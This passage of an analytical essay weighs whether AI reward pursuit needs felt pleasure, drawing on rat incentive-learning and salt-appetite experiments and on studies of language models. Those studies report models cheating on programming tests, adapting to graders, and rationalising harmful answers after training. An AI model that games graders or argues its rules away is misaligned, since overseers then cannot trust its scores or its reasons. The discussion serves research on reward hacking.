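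A better test would convince a model that its score no longer affects its training, its use or anything else. If the model still gave up the task for a higher score, it would probably want the score for its own sake. If it lost interest, it had probably wanted the score as a means to something else. It would be hard to convince a model that dismisses warnings as bluffs, though training it on documents describing this might work better than a statement in the prompt.

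### Habits of pleasing graders

Some behaviour that looks like reward pursuit may just be habit. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex persists even when new information makes it pointless. For example, Claude Fable 5 has mannerisms in its writing that may once have pleased an automatic judge. Even after a user persuades it that the mannerisms are annoying, and it can explain why, it usually keeps using them. By contrast, a model is pursuing reward flexibly if it tries one way of cheating, sees it fail and works out another.

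By this standard, the self-grading experiment could have produced only a reflex. But the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiment showed some flexibility, because they adapted their behaviour to what they had learned about the grader.

Even flexible pursuit of reward may be limited to certain situations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. But nostalgebraist uses this model almost every day for programming and has hardly ever seen it cheat. He compares models to people who learned to aim for marks at school, who don't look for a marking scheme in every conversation at work but would go back to their old tactics in an exam.

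One commenter objected that he relies too heavily on his own experience. The commenter said that other programmers regularly see models cheat in everyday work, and pointed to Højmark and colleagues' results. He replied that he had already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. They now disagree mostly about how often models do this outside settings that resemble a graded test. If models rarely do it elsewhere, they may pursue reward flexibly, but in too few settings to meet the choice test.

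Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what a model learns when a grader rewards behaviour the model has been trained to avoid. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for violating some of these principles.

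In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as maths problems, but lost reward for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. Models that had first learned the constitution were at 60% by then, and had roughly caught up by 120 steps.

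In another experiment, the models were trained on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks with impossible tests, and models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Mixing in rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

But the constitution still had an effect on tasks unlike the ones in training. Some of these tasks described a grading method that was easy to exploit, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". The models that had learned the constitution exploited these methods about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

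If training had given these models a strong general desire to please graders, they should have exploited the thank-you note more readily, because the prompt described exactly how to score well. What they learned seems partly tied to the programming tasks. A weaker general desire that competed with their rules would also fit the results.

The models' reasoning about harmful requests is another reason not to assume that stated motives are the real ones. The models that had learned the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". A grader had rewarded the answers, but the models justified them by reinterpreting their rules. Training can therefore give a model a behaviour along with reasons for it that have nothing to do with reward.

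### Feeling as one possible route to the goal

None of these explanations requires the models to feel anything. The results on programming style show this most clearly. Each copy of o3 read documents describing what the grader now preferred and acted on them, much as Byrnes's smoker might switch to e-cigarettes because of what a friend said. The researchers had never rewarded the copies for following the new preference, so reward could not have attached any pleasure to the new style.

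Knowledge of the reward channel, however, isn't enough by itself to make a model pursue reward. The early version of o3 read the same documents as the late one, but changed its behaviour much less. The finished version, after safety training, was also less inclined than the late one to follow a hint about reward. Training therefore seems to determine how much a model's knowledge of the grader influences its choices. This supports a broad version of the felt-reward argument's third premise, in which credit assignment can attach value to any representation of reward, whether or not it represents a feeling.

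The experiments provide no evidence that pleasure made o3 care about graders, but they can't rule it out. Nobody has established that these models feel nothing, so o3 could have enjoyed earning reward and come to care about graders as a result. Its later response to the documents would then depend on a desire that pleasure had helped to create. Knowledge and credit assignment explain the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, since representations of graders are already known to affect what some models do.

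If that explanation is right, an agent can pursue reward without feeling anything. But the four premises of the felt-reward argument imply only that pleasure is sufficient for pursuing reward, not that it is necessary. An animal that knew nothing about its reward system might still come to want reward by noticing its own pleasure. So the evidence from language models counts against the claim that only a conscious agent could want its reward, but not against the felt-reward argument.

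The rival claim also has a gap at the step corresponding to the felt-reward argument's fourth premise, because these experiments have not yet shown that a model wants reward for its own sake. The self-grading models may have acted only from habit, and o3 may have wanted high scores as a means to something else. The experiments do show that a model can use its knowledge of a grader to choose what to do, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency.

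## Whether consciousness itself makes a difference

Even if a language model can come to care about graders through knowledge alone, conscious pleasure may still make a difference. The best-developed reason to think so comes from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine (2010), who argue in *Pleasures of the Brain* that the body's needs set the value of an animal's goals through conscious pleasure and displeasure.

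### Feeling as a link between needs and goals

Their hedonic interface theory divides the control of behaviour between two systems. The older system consists of reflexes and habits, and the body's needs affect it directly. Rats normally gape at strong salt water, for example, but the first time they taste it while short of salt, they lick instead. The newer system plans by combining a belief about what an action will bring about with a value for the result. A rat presses a lever because it expects sugar water and values it. But this system has no direct connection to the body's needs, so when the rat gets thirsty, the value it gives to sugar water stays the same.

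Feeling is supposed to connect the two systems. When the thirsty rat drinks sugar water, its reflexes respond, and it feels this response as pleasure while tasting the water. Because the rat is conscious of the pleasure and the taste together, the planning system gives sugar water a higher value. After that, the rat can plan with the new value without feeling anything, and even unconsciously.

Habits don't need this link. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times will keep pressing even after the food has lost its value. When researchers temporarily switched off one part of the prefrontal cortex in such rats, the rats took the food's value into account again. This suggests that planning and habit are separate systems that compete for control of behavior.

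If the theory is right, consciousness affects which goals an animal acquires. Pleasure attaches value to something the agent represents, much as in the third premise of the felt-reward argument. But what the rat comes to value is the sugar water, and the pleasure only causes that change. A rat could acquire all its goals this way without ever wanting pleasure for its own sake.

### Tasting before wanting

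The main evidence comes from experiments on incentive learning, which is learning how much something is worth in a particular bodily state. In the best-known experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The lever and chain produced nothing during the test, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned.

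In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes two groups of rats in this test. Before training, both groups had sessions without a lever or chain, in which sugar water and pellets occasionally appeared. One group was hungry during these sessions and the other was thirsty. The rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Those that had drunk it while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

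Changes in hunger have similar effects. *Animal emotion* (Paul and Mendl, 2018) describes an experiment in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate drink. When the researchers later tested some of them hungry and others not, the two groups pressed at the same rate. Rats that had already tried one of these foods while hungry did adjust their pressing. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained while hungry don't press less when they are less hungry, unless they have eaten the pellets while less hungry before.

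In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) list the same pattern for warmth and sexual rewards. But when Paul and Mendl wrote, nobody had reproduced these results in any animal other than rats.

### Nausea and a second taste

Dickinson traces the theory to a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon for the first time in a market square in Palermo and loved it. That evening he was sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back to the square for more watermelon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw the slices, but he took a bite anyway and found it disgusting. His body had acquired an aversion to watermelon after he was sick, yet he went on wanting it until he tasted it again.

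Dickinson and Balleine reproduced this experience in rats. Thirsty rats spent one session pressing a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and the researchers then injected them with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. In a later test without sugar water, the rats pressed the lever as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group went through the same procedure but tasted the sugar water again, in a different cage, before the test, and these rats showed no interest in the lever.

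According to the theory, the second taste lowered the value of sugar water because it made the rats feel sick. The researchers tested this with ondansetron, a drug that prevents nausea. Rats that were on the drug during the second taste later pressed the lever more readily than rats that were not. Other research has found that ondansetron reduces rats' disgust reactions to a sweet taste they associate with illness, but has no detectable effect on how much of the sweet liquid they drink. The drug therefore seems to reduce the disgust while leaving much of what the rats have learned intact.

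The review *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* describes the drug experiment differently. It says the researchers gave ondansetron when they made the rats ill. If so, the drug might have just stopped the aversion from forming, and we would learn little about the second taste. Dickinson helped run the experiment, so his version is more likely to be correct, but the theory depends on this detail. The psychologist Robert Rescorla also reported evidence that rats may not always need a second taste before illness changes how much they press.

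Pleasure seems to work the same way as disgust. The sedative midazolam increases rats' liking reactions to food. Rats that had eaten a tasty food under midazolam later pressed a lever for it more than rats that had eaten it without the drug.

The anti-nausea drug ondansetron made no difference when rats received it during the test. Dickinson and Balleine conclude that feelings set an outcome's value but are not needed when the animal acts on that value. This counts against theories that we choose by how we feel at the time, such as Carruthers's view that we compare options by how pleasant they are to imagine. It doesn't refute them, because the drug might leave other unpleasant feelings in place.

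### Wanting what was never good

The salt experiment seems to show the opposite, that an animal can want something before it has ever enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested 12 rats with a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted the solution into the rat's mouth. Pressing the lever had no effect. A second lever, on the opposite wall, signalled sugar water in the same way, and a third signalled nothing.

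Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing.

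None of them had tasted the strong salt solution since the injection. When they tasted it later that day, they made about 40 times as many liking reactions as on any earlier day. Once their salt levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had another taste of the solution.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this kind of change. For a cue that comes just before its outcome, it amounts to:

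value now = learned value + log κ

Here κ stands for the animal's current bodily state and equals 1 when that state is the same as during training. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the cue then keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and salt deficiency raises κ to 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, and adding this raises the lever's value to 1.0 at once, without the animal tasting the salt again. When a need only makes a good thing better, Zhang and colleagues multiply by κ instead. Multiplying would not work for the salt lever, because −1.3 times any positive number is still negative.

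### Byrnes's reconciliation

The rats in the salt experiment acted as if they knew that salt is good when you lack it, but those in the thirst experiment acted as if they didn't know that sugar water is good when you are thirsty. Byrnes explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of prediction that the learning parts of the brain send to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

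One is a general value estimate of whether a thought will turn out well. It learns from experience, so it can't reflect the value of sugar water to a thirsty rat until the rat has drunk some while thirsty. The others are specific predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste is about to arrive. An innate circuit can respond to the same specific prediction differently in different bodily states. If the circuit contains a rule like "when short of salt, expecting salt is good", the salt lever can become attractive without any new learning about value.

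Byrnes thinks that specific predictions fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes before the outcome, while the general value estimate extends much further ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to where the drink was available, push open a flap and start drinking. The thought of pressing the lever may have been too far ahead of the drink to produce any specific prediction.

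The rats' use of the flap provides some evidence for this explanation. In one of the early studies, rats that had trained while hungry pressed the lever often when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to the food. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. Both groups responded to how hungry they were at the time only when they were close to the food. Similarly, Dickinson's nausea began only when he could see the watermelon.

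Byrnes also discusses an experiment in which salt deficiency did affect lever pressing at once. The rats' cage had two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For one group, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For a second group, the lever opened the plain-water door, and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the rats were short of salt, both groups pressed more, by the same amount. If they had wanted to press because pressing brought salt, the first group should have pressed more than the second. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which motivated them in general, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

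He acknowledges other possible explanations. The thirst result disappears when the sugar water is dilute, probably because it then tastes like ordinary water, which the rats have often drunk while thirsty. The rats in the salt experiment might have learned earlier in life, if they had sometimes eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but worth checking. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is close to his. They think the change was instant because a distinctive cue was present, whereas rats that choose actions from memories of past results do need another taste.

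### Feeling a thing or only consuming it

Neither experiment varied consciousness while keeping everything else the same. A rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty differs from one that hasn't in several ways at once, having had the taste, a reflex response, a change in its body fluids and, presumably, some pleasure. The thirst experiment therefore shows that having drunk sugar water while thirsty matters, but not whether the rat had to feel anything.

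The drugs narrow the cause down to the reaction to the taste. But if rats feel their reactions, a drug that weakens a reaction presumably weakens the feeling too. To show that the feeling changed the value of the goal, researchers would need a case in which the reaction occurred without being felt and the value stayed the same.

A simple learning program that feels nothing would show the same pattern as the rats, including the need to consume the sugar water while thirsty first. Suppose the program stores a value for each reward in each bodily state, and has learned a value of 1 for both sugar water and pellets while hungry. It uses the same values when thirsty until it learns otherwise, so it has no preference in the test. If it then drinks sugar water while thirsty and receives a reward of 3, a learning rate of 0.5 raises that value from 1 to 2, and it will choose the lever. Its value for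 sugar water while hungry stays at 1.

The program still has to turn a need into a reward, but this doesn't have to involve feeling. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a reinforcement learning agent with a drive function, a measure of how far its body is from balance. In a made-up example, the need is the square of the gap between the agent's salt level and the ideal level, and the reward is the amount by which the need falls. If the agent is four units short, the need is 16. A mouthful that supplies one unit reduces it to 9, for a reward of 7. If the agent's level is already ideal, the same mouthful raises the need from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1.

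Dickinson and Balleine accept that needs could be linked to goals without conscious feeling. They compare such a link to a factory gauge that turns the pressure in a vessel into a number a computer can use. They claim that evolution happened to use conscious feeling instead, through a neural process they call mysterious at present. The experiments give us reason to think that animals have some link between needs and goals, but they don't show that the link has to be conscious.

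More recent versions of the theory rely less on consciousness. Burton and Balleine attribute the change in value to emotional feedback from the brain systems that respond to needs, and they leave open how motivation affects conscious states. Paul and Mendl use the theory to define emotion in animals but set aside whether animals feel their emotions.

The experiment with briefly shown faces is a more direct test, though a weak one. The faces changed what people would pay for a drink but not the mood they reported. If an unfelt reaction changed how much they valued the drink, then a conscious feeling isn't needed to set the value of a goal. But they may have had feelings that the questionnaire missed.

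The salt experiment can't rule out a role for consciousness either. Most of the rats made liking reactions while the salt lever was out, so they may have felt pleasure at the sight of it. But the rats approached as soon as the lever came out, and the liking reactions came mainly towards the end of each appearance, which suggests that the attraction didn't depend on the pleasure.

Dickinson and Balleine can also reply to the salt experiment that attraction to a cue belongs to the older system of reflexes and habits, and so needs no feeling. The experiment is a bigger problem for the general idea that an animal must have enjoyed something before it can be drawn to it. Similarly, if an engineer gave the trash robot a built-in rule that made a signal of reward attractive whenever its battery was low, the robot could pursue that signal without ever having enjoyed it.

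### Two robots with the same knowledge

The experiments don't isolate consciousness, but we can try to with a thought experiment. Suppose two trash robots have the same model of the reward channel, including how the sensor in the bin leads to a +1. One robot feels pleasure with every +1, and the other feels nothing. Whether training could give them different goals depends on what effects consciousness has.

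Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical processes cause conscious experiences but experiences have no effects. If this is true, the two robots could have identical networks, and if one learned to press the reward button, so would the other, just as the three robots collected the same cans whatever they felt. They would also say the same things about their feelings, including "I love that glow", although only the conscious one would be right. Consciousness would make no difference to what either robot pursued, so knowing whether a system was conscious would not help anyone predict its goals.

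Functionalists would say that two robots that differ in feeling must also differ in how they work. If only one of them feels pleasure, that robot must have some extra state that plays the role of pleasure. That state could affect what the robot learns to want, so on this view consciousness can make a difference.

But the difference would come from the feeling's functional role, and a robot may need only a small part of that role to acquire a new goal. An internal detector could gain credit without holding the robot's attention or affecting its mood, and few functionalists would call such a detector a feeling. A robot without feelings could then acquire the same goal through a simpler state.

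Third, consciousness might make information available across the mind. On global workspace theories, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. If the glow were broadcast this way, it could affect the robot's plans in every room and on every task. The robot's knowledge of the sensor might have no influence on how it cleaned if that knowledge were confined to a part of the network that only answered questions about engineering. In that case, a robot that felt the glow would be much more likely to come to want its reward than one that only knew about the sensor.

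Consciousness matters most on this view, which fits Dickinson and Balleine's idea that a taste and a pleasure must come together in consciousness. But the advantage comes from the broadcast. If the other robot also broadcast its expectation that the sensor was about to fire, its planning system would have just as much access to reward. On a workspace theory, that expectation would also be conscious, but it wouldn't have to be pleasant. So an agent might need some kind of consciousness to pursue reward flexibly, but it might not need to feel pleasure.

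Feeling could do something that no unfelt state could do only if it had effects beyond those of any mechanism in the robot. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary digital computer, whose program and inputs determine each step. If both robots run the same program on the same inputs, they will make the same choices, whatever either feels.

### Four kinds of agent

The table shows combinations of feeling and knowledge of the reward channel. It assumes that rats and people feel pleasure and that the robots without a glow feel nothing. The goals it lists are predictions about what training would tend to produce.

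| | No model of the reward channel | Model of the reward channel |
|---|---|---|
| **No felt pleasure** | A simple trash robot that receives no information about its reward. It learns to put trash in the bin and has no goal that concerns reward. | A robot that knows about the sensor and the +1. It wants trash in the bin, and may also want the +1 if training credits its thoughts about the sensor. |
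| **Felt pleasure** | A rat that enjoys sugar. It wants sugar, and may also want the pleasure if it can notice and remember it. | A person who knows how a drug acts on the brain. They want many things, including to feel good, and they can look for new ways to do so. |

In the left-hand column, feeling could make a large difference, because pleasure it could notice would give the simple robot a representation of reward. A reward detector without feeling would do the same, but animals rely on the signs of reward they evolved with, and pleasure may be the main one.

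In the right-hand column, both agents can already think about reward, so feeling adds less. Knowledge also lets an agent identify sources of reward it has never encountered, which feeling can't do by itself. A rat that knows nothing about its own brain can seek only the pleasures it has come across or has some sign of, but a robot that understands its wiring can work out that pressing a button it has never touched would send a +1. Language models that respond to what they have read about a grader belong in this column, whether or not they feel anything.

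Feeling could still change *what* an agent in this column wants. Suppose one button gives the glowing robot its glow without a +1, and a second gives it a +1 without the glow. If the robot wants the glow for its own sake, it will press the first button, and by the choice test it will not be pursuing its reward signal. The unfeeling robot, if it wants reward at all, will press the second button. So pleasure might sometimes lead an agent away from its reward signal, and an agent with accurate knowledge and no feelings might pursue that signal more exactly.

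### What feeling might add

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, argue that a motive can work without the feeling that goes with it in people. For example, a chess program defends its queen as stubbornly as an anxious player would, but it doesn't need anxiety to do this, because it searches for moves that lead to a win and losing the queen usually makes winning harder.

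Dickinson and Balleine could agree that the machinery and the feeling are separable in principle, since they accept that an unconscious gauge could have linked needs to goals. Their objection would concern only how animals actually work. For a trained AI system, the relevant question is whether the machinery could exist without the feeling, because training need not arrive at the same solution as evolution. A functionalist might object that machinery as rich as ours would itself be a feeling. Even if so, simpler machinery, like the chess program's, could still produce a motive without a feeling.

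The experiments on wanting and liking support part of this argument because they show that motivation can occur without pleasure. They don't show that it can occur without any feeling, since an animal that wants something without liking it might still feel a craving. To see whether feeling adds anything to the mechanism, we can ask whether an unfelt state could do what pleasure seems to do.

Pleasure is noticeable without any teaching, but an unfelt signal might be too. The salt lever held the rats' attention the first time they saw it in their new state, and Zhang and colleagues classify this kind of attraction as wanting rather than pleasure.

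Pleasure also seems to be much the same across very different activities, which would let it gain credit from all of them. Burton and Balleine describe evidence that animals have some shared response of this kind. In one experiment, rats first learned that a cue signalled water. The researchers then presented that cue together with a new one, followed by food. The rats learned less about the new cue than they otherwise would have, as if the familiar cue had already predicted part of what was good about the food. Food and water must have something in common for the rat, but we can't tell from this result whether the rat feels it.

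In a trained AI system, the reward signal is a single number for every task, and a value estimate predicts that number whether the task is writing a sonnet or solving a maze. Dickinson and Balleine likewise think that the planning system compares goals on a common scale that involves no feeling, even though feelings set many of the values on it. So an unfelt state can be the same across tasks, and it may be more uniform than pleasure, since the pleasures of a hot bath and a good joke don't obviously feel alike.

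Pleasure seems good in itself, and this is the hardest thing about it to replace. Someone enjoying a warm bath doesn't need a further reason to want it to continue. But an agent could believe that the sensor is about to fire and be completely indifferent. If training had to start from something that already seemed good, pleasure would have an advantage over knowledge.

But training doesn't need such a starting point. A thought that leads to reward becomes more influential whether or not it had any appeal before, which is how the robot came to care about cans. An unfelt state can also be an ultimate goal. A chess program pursues winning for its own sake, even when winning leads to nothing else. If seeming good in itself just means having this role in an agent's decisions, an unfelt state can seem good in itself.

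Some philosophers would reply that pleasure really is good, and that we know this by feeling it. An agent that feels pleasure might then conclude, on reflection, that it should seek it, while an agent that had only read about pleasure would lack this evidence. Consciousness could then affect an agent's goals through its beliefs about value, without relying on credit assignment. However, an unfeeling robot that ran the same program as the glowing one would reach the same conclusion and press the same button, though it would be wrong about itself because it would have no pleasure to seek.
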